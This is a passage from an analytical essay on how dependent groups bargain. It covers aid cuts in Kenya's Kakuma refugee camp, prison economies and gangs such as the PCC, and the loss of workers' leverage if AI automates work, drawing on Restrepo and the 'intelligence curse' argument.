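Some later accounts attribute the whole amount to the refugees. SIHMA's *Kakuma Refugee Camp*, for example, puts the camp's market value at $56 million, although people in the town did 71% of the spending. But the IFC's estimate leaves out food that aid agencies handed out directly, so each refugee consumed more than $100 worth of goods.

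Kakuma had more than 2,000 businesses, including cafés, tailors, barbers and phone shops. Most of the small general stores were run by the owner alone. Aid remained refugees' main source of income, and aid organisations were their main employers. The IFC's finding about dependence on aid is more convincing because the IFC wanted to attract companies to Kakuma and had little reason to understate the camp's commercial promise.

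Food retailing was one of the biggest trades. In October 2018, Betts, Delius and colleagues interviewed 730 people who ran a food shop or had applied for a contract to accept aid vouchers (*Doing Business in Kakuma*, 2019). The World Food Programme (WFP), the United Nations agency that feeds the camp, sent these vouchers to refugees' phones. Refugees could spend the vouchers, called Bamba Chakula (Swahili for "get your food"), only at shops with a contract.

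Sixty-nine percent of the traders bought only from the five largest wholesalers. Kenyan Somalis owned four of these, and an Ethiopian refugee owned the fifth. Fewer than 6% of food shops sold anything the owner had grown or gathered. Refugees could choose from hundreds of shops, but most of what the shops took in soon went to a few wholesalers and then to suppliers outside the camp.

Traders had a little bargaining power with the wholesalers. Some, including about two-thirds of the shops with voucher contracts in Kalobeyei, formed buying groups to ask for better prices. Wholesalers also gave contracted shops more credit, because they knew customers would have vouchers to spend. In Kakuma, contracted shops made about $770 a month in profit, compared with $190 for other food shops. Their owners also tended to have more schooling and more money to start with, so the contract explains only part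 of the difference.

Betts and colleagues estimate that food shops in Kakuma and Kalobeyei sold about $3 million worth of goods a month. Refugees bought roughly $1 million of this with vouchers, and they also ate rations worth $1.7 million. Aid therefore paid directly for about 57% of their food, not counting what they bought with wages from aid agencies. These figures are rough. Sales of $3 million a month come to $36 million a year, more than double the IFC's estimate of all spending by people in the camp two years earlier. Kalobeyei accounts for some of the gap, and Betts and colleagues suspect that some shopkeepers overstated their sales.

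### Limits on work and movement

Refugees in Kakuma depend on aid partly because of Kenyan law. The government requires most refugees to live in Kakuma or Dadaab, another remote group of camps, and to get permission to travel elsewhere. Few can get formal jobs. Aid agencies therefore take them on as "incentive workers", who are officially volunteers and receive much less than a Kenyan would for the same work. A refugee nurse who wants more money can't credibly threaten to leave for a job in Nairobi.

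Growing food is not a realistic alternative. Most refugees farmed or kept animals before they came to Kakuma, but the land is very dry and the rules restrict their ownership of livestock. The Refugees Act of 2021 promised a right to work, a right to own property and freedom of movement within designated areas. However, *Aid Cuts and the Politics of Refugee Hosting* (MacDonald, 2026) reports that people in Kakuma still need formal permission to move elsewhere in Kenya for work.

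### What hosts gain from refugees

The people who live around Kakuma, mostly Turkana, are among the poorest in Kenya. About 72% of Turkana County's residents live in poverty, compared with 68% of refugees. Many residents benefit from the camp. They use its clinics and schools, work for aid agencies and refugee families, and sell refugees firewood, charcoal and livestock. In May 2025, 71% of the residents MacDonald surveyed agreed that local people benefited.

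MacDonald cites a 2018 study by Alix-Garcia and colleagues, who used satellite measurements of light at night and found that local economic activity increased as refugees arrived. Light is a useful measure where official statistics are poor, but it can't show who gained. A family with no electricity could earn more from selling goats without making the area brighter.

In simulations of the economy within 10 kilometres of three camps for Congolese refugees in Rwanda, each additional adult refugee who received cash aid raised real income in the area by $205 to $253 a year, although the aid itself was only $120 to $126. In the local income formula, that would mean people spent 40% to 50% of their income locally. The gains were smaller when refugees received food instead of cash, because people who are given maize have less reason to buy from local farmers.

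Hosts therefore have something to lose if refugees leave, which could make them the refugees' allies. But refugees can buy charcoal from their neighbours only if they have money, and in Kakuma most of that money originally comes from aid.

### The ration cuts

WFP had already been reducing rations in Kakuma when the United States, its largest donor, cut foreign aid in early 2025. The US had provided 47% of WFP's funding in Kenya. In August WFP stopped giving everyone the same ration and sorted households into four categories. Category 1 was for households it considered most vulnerable, such as those headed by children, and Category 4 for those it considered self-reliant. The table uses MacDonald's figures to show rations as a share of minimum food needs.

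| Date | Category 1 | Category 2 | Category 3 | Category 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before July 2023 | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| February 2025 | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| June 2025 | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| August 2025 | 40% | 20% | None | None |
| October–November 2025 | 55% | 35% | 20% | None |

WFP also suspended cash payments in June and later resumed them for Categories 1 to 3. MacDonald says almost half of registered refugees lost all their food aid in August, while allAfrica's *Why It's a Bad Idea to Triage Refugee Food Aid* says a third did. That article's researchers met people who appeared to be in the wrong category, including a single mother in Category 3 who had young children and no job. People who lost their food aid had a strong incentive to say that officials had made a mistake, but nearly everyone in Kakuma was poor, so even an accurate ranking would have left hungry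 people without rations.

Murphy, Barry-Jester and Otieno (2025), in *After Trump Officials Cut Food Aid to Kenya, Children Starved to Death*, report that thousands of children became malnourished and some died. In Dadaab, which also lost aid, one man told Context that he had gone without food assistance for the first time in 30 years (*Refugees in Kenya risk 'slow starvation' as donors slash aid*).

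### Shops and credit after the cuts

The best measurement of what happens to a camp economy when aid falls comes from a smaller cut in 2023. An Oxford team interviewed 622 households in Kakuma ten times over a year. In the middle of the eighth round, WFP cut payments by 20%, from about $17 a person per month to $13. Because the order of interviews was random, the team could compare households interviewed just before the cut with those interviewed just after.

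The share of households eating one meal a day or less rose from about 43% to 51%, according to allAfrica's *Cut to the Bone*, and people ate 145 fewer calories a day. Spending per person fell by 22%. If refugees had been able to replace the lost aid by working more for one another, spending would have fallen by much less than the aid did.

Credit made the cut worse. Families in Kakuma often leave their aid cards or SIM cards with a shopkeeper, who gives them food on credit and collects the money when the aid arrives. Suppose a family of five receives $85 a month, and the shopkeeper lets it owe up to one month's aid. Each month it pays off $85 and takes another $85 worth of food. If the aid drops to $65, the family still owes $20 after paying all of it to the shopkeeper. The shopkeeper also lowers its credit limit to $65, so it can take only $45 worth of food that month, $40 less than before,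 even though its aid fell by $20.

Sterck and Bruni (2025), in *The Welfare and General Equilibrium Impacts of Aid Cuts*, report that informal lending collapsed after the 2023 cut and that households used up their assets. Food prices also fell, which slightly reduced the harm. Prices in Radford's camp fell too when cigarettes ran short. His fellow prisoners eventually ran out of food to sell, whereas Kakuma's shopkeepers could order more from wholesalers but had too few customers who could pay.

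By June 2025 aid was worth only about $5 a person per month and the vouchers had stopped. The chair of one of Kakuma's markets said his daily sales had dropped from around $150 to $30, according to allAfrica's *Refugee Entrepreneurs in Kenya's Kakuma Camp Struggle to Survive Aid Cuts*. Another shopkeeper, a former nurse, said she had always lived on WFP's rice, beans and oil and used her profits for extras such as soap and charcoal. The cuts therefore took away both her customers and her own food.

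Sharing between neighbours also became harder. Families with slightly more had usually helped those with less, but many now had nothing to spare. Some worried that giving food away would reveal they were in a better category. Shopkeepers felt obliged to help people they knew, and one who kept doing so said the shop was "slowly dying".

### What the protests changed

Refugees protested against ration cuts in March 2025, according to PBS's *In one of Africa's largest refugee camps, food rations are halved*, but WFP cut rations again in June. Larger protests followed in July, when WFP announced the four categories. Someone set fire to a WFP food store, and police killed at least two people. The unrest delayed food distribution by two weeks, so the refugees themselves suffered much of the immediate harm. WFP still introduced the categories in August.

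Two or three months later, WFP raised rations and gave Category 3 some food and cash. The protests may have contributed to this by making it obvious how dangerous it was to leave so many people without food. But WFP also needed money, and Murphy and colleagues report that the United States released funds to keep food distribution going until at least March 2026. ProPublica reports that American and Kenyan officials had also spent months warning the Trump administration about the consequences. None of these accounts traces the new money to the protests. Refugees had also asked for equal rations but didn't get them, and people in Category 4 still received nothing.

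The protesters had trouble putting pressure on the people who controlled the money. El Alto's residents could cut off fuel to their own government, and Argentina's piqueteros could hold up deliveries to the capital. A riot in Kakuma could damage a warehouse and embarrass Kenyan officials, but it did very little harm to the American government. Refugees might have caused more disruption by blocking the main road from Nairobi to South Sudan, which passes through Kakuma, but that would have hurt Kenyan and South Sudanese traders, who had no control over American aid either.

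Most people displaced by AI would be able to vote in the country that pays their benefits, which would put them in a stronger position than the refugees. But if the profits from AI go mainly to a few rich countries, displaced people elsewhere may depend on foreign aid. They would then have the same difficulty as people in Kakuma, because the government they vote for would not have the money to meet their demands.

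### Households in early 2026

In February 2026, researchers interviewed 383 refugee households in Kakuma, Kalobeyei and Dadaab that had received four cash payments from a group of charities. IMPACT Initiatives' *The Kenya Cash Consortium Alert-Based Cash Assistance to Disaster-Affected Communities* reports that 94% named aid as a main source of income and 11% named self-employment.

In Kakuma, the share of these households with very poor diets had fallen from 38% in January 2025 to 21%. But 74% still suffered moderate hunger, only 1% could meet all their basic needs, and two-thirds expected another crisis to leave them completely unable to meet their survival needs. The charities had chosen these families because disasters had affected them, and then gave them extra money, so these families may have been worse or better off than their neighbours.

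Markets were still open, and more than half of the households across the three places could walk to one in under 15 minutes. The main obstacle was money, as 60% reported financial barriers to using markets, most often high prices. People could still buy and sell after the cuts, but the camp economy had not given many of them another way to support themselves.

### Whether hosts gave refugees a say

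The benefits to hosts might have helped refugees politically. In 2018 the IFC thought Turkana's county government would be unlikely to support closing Kakuma, because the county saw the camp's economic potential. Kenya's national government had announced in 2016 that it would close Dadaab, so local opposition to closure could be valuable. If local voters would lose jobs and clinics when a camp closed, their politicians have a reason to object, even though the refugees can't vote.

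The aid cuts weakened this support. MacDonald compared national surveys from 2023 and 2026 and found that support for hosting refugees had fallen in Turkana and Garissa, the two main hosting counties, relative to the rest of Kenya. The relative fall was about a third of the usual spread in people's answers. Residents of these counties had been more welcoming than other Kenyans, and the fall brought them close to the national average. The surveys were more than two years apart and cover only two hosting counties, so other events could account for some of the change.

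MacDonald also interviewed 205 people living near Kakuma three times between May and September 2025, which makes the role of the cuts clearer. People whose households lost a job, healthcare or another benefit from the camp became more favourable to closing it, while neighbours who had lost nothing did not. The bargaining rule predicts this, since hosts who no longer gain from the refugees lose less if they go. The refugees therefore lost some local support just when they most needed it.

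Most residents who answered the question in September still wanted the camp to stay open. Nearly two-thirds of the reasons they gave were economic, and about a fifth were humanitarian. Those who wanted it closed mostly cited insecurity, which had grown as hungry people stole and competed with the Turkana for firewood.

Sympathy mattered more than aid in an experiment in which residents rated imaginary situations. An end to war in the refugees' home country reduced support for hosting them by 0.63 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.19 points for an end to all international aid. Residents may therefore go on helping refugees even when they don't gain financially. But sympathy doesn't give refugees bargaining power, because they can't increase it by withholding anything.

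Kenya's government has promised refugees a larger place in the economy. In March 2025 it launched the Shirika Plan, which would turn the camps into settlements where refugees and Kenyans live and work together. Kakuma would become a municipality, and Turkana's county government would gradually take over services from aid agencies. SIHMA estimates that the plan would cost about $943 million.

There is little sign that refugees won this plan by bargaining or that they have much control over it. Several refugees in Kakuma told reporters in 2025 that they had heard of it but didn't know how it would help them. Refugees also could not vote for the county government that would run their services. In MacDonald's 2026 survey, nine in ten Kenyans had not heard of the plan, so it is not yet a popular cause among hosts either.

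The plan could still improve refugees' bargaining position if it gave them real freedom to work. A nurse who could take a job in Nairobi would have a fallback that did not depend on WFP, and an aid agency would have to pay enough to keep her. But the law offers free movement only within designated areas. The plan also needs money, and the aid group Welthungerhilfe says the government can't make up for the fall in foreign funding. Gachane reports in *How Kenya's refugee inclusion agenda faces water, health and education gaps* that refugees and hosts in Turkana are already short of basic services.

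## Prison markets and prison gangs

Prisoners, like the refugees in Kakuma, depend on supplies from outside and cannot leave. In many places, though, they cook and do the laundry for the prison, so they can withhold their labour. A few prison gangs can also order violence outside the prison.

### Noodles as money

Prisoners trade coffee, cigarettes, books and haircuts, according to Prison Journalism Project's *Cost of Prison*. Most prisons ban cash, so prisoners need something else to set prices in. Radford's fellow prisoners used cigarettes, but some American prisoners now use instant noodles.

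The sociologist Michael Gibson-Light spent a year interviewing nearly 60 prisoners and staff at a men's state prison that held thousands (Connecticut Public, 2016). Prisoners called ramen packets "soups" and traded them for smuggled fruit or for having their laundry done. Fox News' *In America's Prisons, Ramen More Precious Than Cigarettes* reports that a packet that cost 59 cents could buy five hand-rolled cigarettes worth $2. Prisoners who could freely buy packets for 59 cents would have had no reason to trade $2 worth of tobacco for one, so the gap suggests that many had no money to spend or could not buy as many packets as they wanted.

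Gibson-Light links the use of noodles as currency to worse food. In the early 2000s the prison replaced one of its three daily hot meals with a cold sandwich and a small bag of chips, according to ABA Journal's *Rise of ramen noodles as jailhouse currency shows 'punitive frugality' of prisons*. Prisoners were still trading cigarettes, so a lack of tobacco is unlikely to be the main reason for the switch to noodles. Gibson-Light uses the term "punitive frugality", which University of Arizona's *Noodles Supplant Cigarettes as Prison Currency of Choice* explains as prisons cutting services and leaving prisoners and their families to make up the difference. Bardelli, Gillespie and Tu (2023), in *Surviving austerity*, describe the same shift of costs across American prisons and jails. But the noodle study covers only one unnamed prison, so it can't show how many others use noodles as money.

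Some prison trade does much more harm than the trade in noodles. *Prisoner Society in an Era of Psychoactive Substances, Organised Crime* (2020), a study of prison life in Britain, found that synthetic drugs had given suppliers far more wealth and status and had created new kinds of victims.

### How much money comes in

Many of the goods that prisoners in the US trade come from the prison shop, or commissary. Prison wages are too low to pay for most of what prisoners buy there. The figures in the table come from three publications by the Prison Policy Initiative, a research group that campaigns against mass imprisonment: *Paging anti-trust lawyers*, *New report, The Company Store, questions fairness and purpose of prison commissaries* and *The multi-million dollar market of sending money to an incarcerated loved one*.

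| Measure | Where | Amount per prisoner per year |
|---|---|---|
| Sales in prison shops | 28 states, from a 2013 survey | $674 |
| Spending in prison shops | Illinois, Massachusetts and Washington | $947 |
| Typical pay for a job such as cooking or cleaning | The same three states | $180 to $660 |
| Money sent to prisoners | Nevada, Ohio and Wyoming in 2011, Pennsylvania in 2014 | $737 |

A prisoner who spent $947 would need $287 from other sources after earning $660, or $767 after earning $180. The prison economy therefore depends on money from outside, much of it from families. About three-quarters of the spending in the three states went on food and drink.

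Estimates of national prison shop sales are rough. The Prison Policy Initiative multiplied the $674 average by the number of prisoners in the other 22 states, which brings sales in all state prisons to about $866 million a year. If the three states with detailed records were typical, the total would be about $1.2 billion. An earlier estimate that included local jails was $1.6 billion, and Pacific Standard's *Are Prison Commissaries Fair?* reports that the true figure may be higher. The Prison Policy Initiative now estimates that phone calls and shop purchases together cost families $5.6 billion a year, up from its older figure of $2.9 billion, though better data may account for some of the increase.

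These figures don't measure trade between prisoners. A packet of noodles counts once, when the shop sells it, even if prisoners later trade it for a haircut, then a stamp, then a cigarette. The figures also leave out drugs and phones that visitors or staff smuggle in. *A Hole at the Center of the State* (Lessing 2014) points out that guards who take bribes may have an interest in a calm, well-run black market.

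### Why prisoners form gangs

Prisoners can't ask a court to collect a debt for smuggled goods. The economist David Skarbek argues that gangs arise partly to do this job. *Covenants without the Sword?* (Skarbek 2016) starts from the idea that prisoners create their own rules when officials don't provide enough order. In a small prison, gossip and ostracism are enough to enforce these rules. Fifty prisoners form only 1,225 possible pairs, and when someone cheats one person, the others soon hear about it. In a prison of 3,000, there are about 4.5 million pairs, and most of the people a prisoner meets are strangers.

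*Prison Gangs and the Community Responsibility System* describes how gangs make it possible to lend to strangers by taking responsibility for their members. Suppose a new arrival wants ten packets of noodles on credit from a man in another group. The lender doesn't know him but knows his gang. If the borrower doesn't pay, his gang must pay for him or punish him, because otherwise nobody will lend to its other members. The gang therefore has a reason to watch what its members borrow, and prisoners without a gang find it hard to get credit or protection.

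California's history fits this account. In the interview *Why We Have Prison Gangs*, Skarbek says the state had prisons for more than a century before it had prison gangs, which emerged in the late 1950s. New prisoners now have almost no choice but to join a racially segregated group under one of the large gangs.

Skarbek also compares prisons in several countries. California imprisons far fewer women than men, and its women's prisons have no comparable gangs. English prisons often hold people near home, where newcomers may already have friends in common with other prisoners. Scandinavian officials run small prisons well enough that prisoners have less need for rules of their own. In Bolivia, officials provide so little that prisoners at San Pedro, in La Paz, run much of daily life, but largely through elected representatives. These contrasts support the theory, but the countries also differ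 in wealth, drug markets and sentencing, and a handful of cases is too few to separate these influences. *The Social Order of the Underworld*, a Cato Institute review of Skarbek's book on American gangs, notes that there is little data on the inner workings of prisons.

The political scientist Benjamin Lessing accepts much of this account but objects to comparing prison gangs with merchant guilds or pirate crews, which made their own rules where governments were weak. Lessing argues that the state gives prison gangs power over people outside prison by continually locking those people up. The Mexican Mafia, a California prison gang, taxes drug dealers in Los Angeles who expect to be under its power in prison one day.

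Lessing models how much a gang can charge. In a simplified version, suppose a dealer has a 50% chance of going to prison. Prison would be as bad for him as losing 100 without the gang's help, but only 40 with it. He would pay up to half of the difference, or 30, to stay on good terms with the gang. If the police become more active and his chance of prison rises to 80%, he would pay up to 48. Doubling the length of sentences, with the risk still at 50%, would raise the most he would pay to 60. A crackdown can therefore reduce crime and still make the gang richer, unless the police mainly catch the dealers who obey it. Officials can also strengthen gangs by housing prisoners according to presumed membership, which places newcomers among gang members.

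### The Alabama prison strike of 2022

Prisoners in Alabama tried to use their labour as leverage. On 26 September 2022, thousands of them refused to work in kitchens and factories and on rubbish crews, according to The Marshall Project's *Alabama Said Prison Strike Was Under Control* (2022). Tryens-Fernandes (2022) reports that Alabama is one of seven American states that pay prisoners nothing for such work.

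The strikers wanted changes in the law more than better conditions. Labor Notes' *Society Has Shut Down On Us* lists among their demands guaranteed parole for everyone who met fixed criteria and the repeal of a law that lengthens sentences for repeat offenders. The parole board had refused 89% of eligible prisoners that year, according to figures cited in WNYC Studios' *Inmates Strike Alabama State Prisons*.

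The prisoners' labour was clearly worth something to the state, but there was no wage bill to measure it by. At the federal minimum wage of $7.25 an hour, a full-time worker costs about $15,000 a year, so replacing a thousand prisoners would cost about $15 million a year in wages alone. When the prisoners stopped working, rubbish piled up in walkways and dormitories, and staff had to do prisoners' jobs (San Quentin News' *Alabama incarcerated workers statewide go on strike*). Officials also made prisoners from work-release centres, who normally had jobs outside, fill in for the strikers (Bhamwiki's *2022 Alabama prison strike*).

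The strike hurt the prisoners sooner than it hurt the state. Officials cut meals from three a day to two, served them cold, and stopped visits and recreation. Some prisoners called this an attempt to starve them out, while officials said they had nobody to cook, according to The Marshall Project's *What an Alabama Prisoners Strike Tells Us About Prison Labor* (2022). Both may be true, since hunger could help end the strike even if officials had no cooks. The officials who wanted to end the strike also controlled the shop. Replacing the missing meal with noodles at 59 cents a packet would cost about $18 a month, which an unpaid worker could get only from family or other prisoners.

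Truthout's *Alabama Prison Strikers Demands Push for Decarceration*, which is sympathetic to the strikers, reports that officials sent in riot squads and put a well-known organiser, Robert Earl Council, in solitary confinement. Governor Kay Ivey called the demands "unreasonable". Vera Institute of Justice's *What You Need to Know About the Alabama Prison Strike* reports that the strikers paused in October to give officials time to respond and threatened to resume if officials did not. None of these accounts reports a concession on parole or sentencing.

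The governor had strong reasons to refuse. Shortening sentences could lose her votes, while serving prisoners cold sandwiches for a few weeks would probably lose her very few. Other prisoners could replace some of the strikers, and the work they withheld was cooking and cleaning for themselves. A demand for better meals would have been easier to grant, but it was not what the strikers most wanted.

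### The PCC and the attacks of May 2006

In 1992 police killed 111 prisoners after a riot at São Paulo's Carandiru prison. Survivors founded the First Command of the Capital (PCC, from its Portuguese initials) the next year, promising to prevent another massacre. *Legitimacy in Criminal Governance* (Lessing and Denyer Willis, 2019) reports that by 2018 the PCC had about 29,000 members and controlled more than 135 prisons in the state of São Paulo alone.

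In May 2006 the authorities moved hundreds of suspected PCC members to maximum-security prisons. The gang started riots in dozens of prisons and attacked police, banks and buses across São Paulo. People stayed at home, and the city came to a halt for four days. The gang also had a grievance besides the transfers. Harvard Law School's *Report documents role of state violence and corruption in organized crime* describes evidence that police had spent the previous year extorting money from PCC leaders, partly by kidnapping and abusing their relatives.

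The attacks stopped after officials met the PCC's leader, known as Marcola, in person. Lessing reports that the government made a series of concessions on prison policy. A former prosecutor told Lessing that the PCC had gained "power, in the political arena", because officials now had to take it into account. Lessing and Denyer Willis suspect that an unspoken agreement has kept relations mostly calm since, apart from renewed conflict in 2012.

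Lessing also argues that the attacks helped defeat Geraldo Alckmin, who had recently been São Paulo's governor, in that year's presidential election. The attacks may have hurt him, but he lost by more than 20 percentage points, and his party kept the governorship of São Paulo.

Alabama's strikers could make prisons dirty and expensive to run, but the PCC could shut down Brazil's largest city and offer to end the shutdown. *Counterproductive punishment* (Lessing, 2017) argues that a gang gains leverage over the state both by organising violence and by holding it back. In the earlier bargaining example, a blockade was worth more to the workers the less they lost by carrying it out. PCC leaders were already in prison and could send others to fight, so they lost little themselves.

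People outside the PCC suffered most of the violence. São Paulo's prosecutors count 564 dead, according to Conectas' *Understand the decision by the STJ that recognizes the May Crimes* (2026). JURIST's *UN rights experts urge Brazil to deliver justice* (2026) puts the number of police and prison officers killed at 59, although the Harvard report counted 43 state officials. Human rights groups and victims' families attribute more than 500 other deaths to reprisals by police and death squads. The victims were disproportionately young Black men from poor neighbourhoods, and many had no known connection to the PCC.

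The Harvard researchers found signs of police executions in 122 killings. São Paulo's elite homicide unit identified the killers in 12 of 14 killings of state agents, but in only 4 of 34 killings in which it suspected police. In August 2026 Brazil's Superior Court of Justice ruled that a five-year time limit did not bar a lawsuit against the state over the killings. State courts must still decide whether São Paulo is liable.

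### How the PCC governs from prison

A state official gave Graham Denyer Willis more than 500 computer files that police had seized from the PCC in 2012. They cover about a year of its drug trade in the interior of São Paulo state. The PCC bought crack for 6,500 reais a kilo and supplied it to dealers on credit for 8,500, so it would break even if they failed to repay 23.5% of what they owed. Lessing and Denyer Willis's estimates of the unpaid share range from 14% to 27%, and most are below the break-even point.

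Each month, the PCC spent about $45,500 of the drug money on welfare, mainly buses and vans that took members' families to visit distant prisons. It spent much less on phones and couriers. The files record no salaries for the members who ran the trade. Inside the prisons, the PCC gives food, medicine and soap to some of the poorest prisoners, bans rape and theft, and bargains with officials over family visits.

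The PCC's punishments for debt look surprisingly mild. A member who didn't pay was suspended for 15 days, then expelled if he still owed money. Of 203 punishments in the files, only one was an execution, and the rest were suspensions and expulsions. The PCC kept careful records of each person's past offences, so other members could find out whom not to trust. Lessing and Denyer Willis conclude that fair procedures and the harm of a bad reputation largely replaced the violence that other gangs use.

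Even a mild punishment can be frightening if it means losing protection in a crowded, dangerous prison. Of 63 people the PCC expelled over bad debts, 27 had fled their home towns. Researchers disagree about whether prisoners obey the PCC mainly from shared values or from fear. The files come from one region and one year, and an official may have left some out, although Denyer Willis watched the copying and saw no sign of this. They also date from after the PCC had killed its rivals, when it may have needed less violence.

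### The dispute over São Paulo's fall in homicides

The PCC also settles disputes in São Paulo's favelas, the poor neighbourhoods where governments provide few services. It bans killings that its own tribunals have not approved. São Paulo's homicide rate fell from almost 50 per 100,000 people in 1999 to 10 in 2013, and researchers disagree about how much of this the PCC caused.

*Pax Monopolista and Crime* (Biderman, De Mello and colleagues, 2018) used calls to a crime hotline to estimate when the PCC entered each favela, then compared crime in favelas it had entered with crime in those it had not. The PCC's arrival reduced violent crime by 11% according to the paper's summary, or 8% according to its introduction, and had no effect on property crime. If homicides had fallen by the same 11% everywhere, the rate would have dropped only from 50 to 44.5. The actual decline also began before the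 PCC spread through the favelas.

Other researchers give the state most of the credit. Igarapé Institute's *Violent crime in São Paulo has dropped dramatically. Is this why?* finds changes in policing and strict gun controls the most convincing explanation. Freire (2018), in *Evaluating the Effect of Homicide Prevention Strategies in São Paulo, Brazil*, also credits state policy, according to Pantaleão (2025), in *Peace Dividends*. Pantaleão objects that Freire dates the PCC's dominance to 2006, which is too late because the group mostly spread between 2003 and 2006. He adds that homicides fell fastest in the favelas. He also criticises Justus, Cerqueira and colleagues (2018), in *The 'São Paulo Mystery'*, for measuring the PCC's strength in each town by the number of attacks there in 2006, since its leaders chose their targets strategically.

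The favela comparison is the best evidence that the PCC saved some lives, but it suggests a modest effect. The comparison could understate the effect if fear of the PCC's prison tribunals restrained people in places the gang had not yet entered. Even so, the PCC is unlikely to explain most of a decline that started without it.

### Who gained and who paid

The PCC's neighbours may have gained economically. Pantaleão compared 206 areas of the city that the PCC entered at different times and found that its arrival raised formal jobs by 15.5% and formal businesses by 23.7%. Nearly all of the growth was in commerce. Shopkeepers could benefit from fewer robberies, and the PCC did not systematically extort them, because drugs brought in enough money. Some of the increase may come from existing informal shops registering. Satellite images also showed favelas growing slightly brighter at night, but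 that result disappears under one newer statistical method.

In return, residents live under a court they did not choose. Lessing and Denyer Willis cite a case in which the PCC tried a non-member for stealing from a local drug business and sentenced him to a beating. Residents also face the risk that the PCC and the police will fight again, as they did in 2012.

Ordinary prisoners gained some safety, the poorest received help, and members' families could visit more easily. But five years after the 2006 attacks, the detention centres where prisoners had rioted were more crowded than before. Members pay monthly dues and must buy tickets in the PCC's raffles. Young recruits risked their lives carrying out attacks in 2006 in return for good standing if they went to prison. Peaceful protest can also involve coercion. Lessing reports that the Comando Vermelho, an older gang from Rio de Janeiro,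 often forced other prisoners to join its hunger strikes.

Leaders can gain much more than their followers when they bargain directly with a government. In March 2012 El Salvador's main gangs agreed to a truce in prison, and the national homicide rate quickly fell by 60%. The government moved top leaders from isolation to lower-security prisons and gave them access to mobile phones. Other Salvadorans benefited from the drop in murders, but only as long as the leaders kept their side of the deal.

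The truce broke down within about two years, and killings rose again. From 2022 the government jailed tens of thousands of people, including many with no proven link to a gang, and cut prisoners off from the outside. Killings then fell to very low levels. Lessing's model is consistent with this, even though it predicts that many crackdowns strengthen gangs. In the drug dealer example, membership was valuable because the gang could reduce the hardship of prison from 100 to 40. If officials isolate prisoners so completely that the hardship is 100 with or without the gang, the dealer has no reason to pay for its help.

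## What leverage would be left if work and policing were automated

El Salvador's government needed thousands of soldiers, police and guards to break the gangs' bargaining power through mass arrests and isolation. Governments have always needed people to carry out their orders, and owners have needed people to work for them and buy from them. If machines met these needs, governments and owners would lose much less when displaced people refused to cooperate.

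| What people can do | What owners or governments lose | What would remove the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Stop working | Output | Machines that can do all essential work |
| Stop buying | Profit on sales | Other buyers, or better uses for the same resources |
| Stop paying tax | Revenue | Taxes on AI profits |
| Vote against the government | Office | Elections that no longer decide much |
| Block roads and sites | Deliveries and production | Other routes, or machines that clear the blockade |
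| Refuse orders, as soldiers or police | The ability to use force | Machines that can use force |

### Strikes

Restrepo ends the paper on AGI by observing that the economy would collapse today if half of us stopped working, whereas in an AGI world "we would not be missed". This follows from a limit on labour's share of output. With Q for compute and H for human labour, as before:

labour's largest possible share = H / (Q + H)

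H is 10^28 operations per second for ten billion people, on the earlier estimate. If machines have 10^30, labour's share is at most about 1%, and a strike by half of humanity would reduce output by about 0.5%.

| Machine compute (operations per second) | Labour's largest possible share | Most that output falls if half of humanity strikes |
|---|---|---|
| 10^28 | 50% | 25% |
| 10^29 | 9% | 4.5% |
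| 10^30 | 1% | 0.5% |

Even these figures overstate the strikers' leverage. In the long run of Restrepo's model, workers earn what they add to output, so if a strike cuts output by 0.5%, the strikers lose wages equal to the lost output and the owners of the compute earn as much as before. This corresponds to the row in the earlier bargaining example where the gain from cooperation is zero.

A strike today would hurt owners badly. Workers receive about 60% of American output. In a standard model with that share, if half of them stopped working, output would drop from 100 to 66 and the income of capital owners from 40 to 26. The real loss would probably be larger, because the model assumes that machines can partly fill in for any missing worker, which they can't yet do in a hospital, for example.

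The formula does not show when the change would happen. Restrepo puts the world's current compute at about 10^21 operations per second, which equals a thousand brains at 10^18 each. Even if compute doubled every year, it would take 30 years to reach 10^30. But a job may need far less compute than a whole brain uses. If 10^15 operations per second were enough to replace a worker, H would be 10^25, and labour's share would fall to 1% once machines had 10^27, which would take 20 years instead of 30.

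Until machines can do all the bottleneck work, some people could still stop the economy. Restrepo expects workers whose tasks machines cannot yet do to earn large temporary premiums. Suppose an automated port earns its owners 10 million a day and depends on 50 technicians, each paid 1,000 a day, to repair the cranes. A strike that shuts the port would cost the owners 200 times what it costs the strikers. The dockers who used to unload the ships would have no such power unless the technicians struck on their behalf. The owners would also have a strong incentive to automate crane repair, which would end the technicians' premium.

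The technicians' position depends partly on what companies choose to automate. *Last Place in the AI-First Economy* (Mateescu, Nguyen and Pinto, 2026) describes the rush to adopt AI as a series of deliberate economic decisions and calls for research to support workers' organising and bargaining. This advice is useful while employers still need workers to agree to something, but less useful to people who have already lost their jobs.

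### Boycotts

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al.) notes that consumer spending makes up about 70% of American GDP. Owners might therefore seem to need customers even if they no longer needed workers.

A boycott can hurt one company without hurting owners as a group. If shoppers move 1,000 of spending from one supermarket to another, and each earns a 5% profit on sales, the first loses 50 in profit and the second gains 50.

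The same problem undermines the popular argument that owners would have to give people money so that somebody could buy their products. Suppose owners pay 100 in tax, which the government gives to displaced people. They spend it all on goods that take 60 worth of land, energy and compute to make. The owners get their 100 back, but they have used 60 worth of resources that they could have used to make things for themselves. If people refused to buy anything, the owners would still have those resources. Extra spending would have benefited owners in the 1930s because their factories were idle, but it would do much less for owners whose machines were already busy.

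*Defining the Intelligence Curse*, a chapter from a 2025 essay series by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, suggests that companies in an automated economy would trade land, energy, compute and robots with one another and with other powerful actors. Very rich people might want to use machines to colonise Mars. Drago and Laine think much of the economy could eventually run without human consumers.

Companies that sell to the public would lose a great deal as work was automated. A café chain whose customers have no wages will close, so its owners have good reason to support cash payments to the unemployed. Such companies could be allies of displaced people for as long as the companies had money and influence. People who trade only with one another have less to offer these allies, since they buy nothing from them and so cannot boycott them.

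### Taxes and the "intelligence curse"

Governments have depended on their citizens for taxes, work and military service. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this dependence encouraged governments to provide schools and extend political rights. If most revenue came from AI companies, governments would lose one of their main reasons to keep citizens productive and content. Sharing out the companies' profits would feed people but also make them dependent on the government. Argentina's government has already used such dependence as leverage by threatening to stop the benefits of people who blocked roads.

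Drago and Laine call the problem the intelligence curse, after the "resource curse" that many researchers see in oil-rich countries. Their argument goes as follows:

1. In most countries, governments collect more tax when people produce more.
2. They therefore pay for schools, roads and courts, and protect small businesses.
3. These make people richer and better able to make demands, which governments sometimes grant even at a cost to themselves.
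4. If AI produces nearly everything, a better-educated population brings in no extra revenue.
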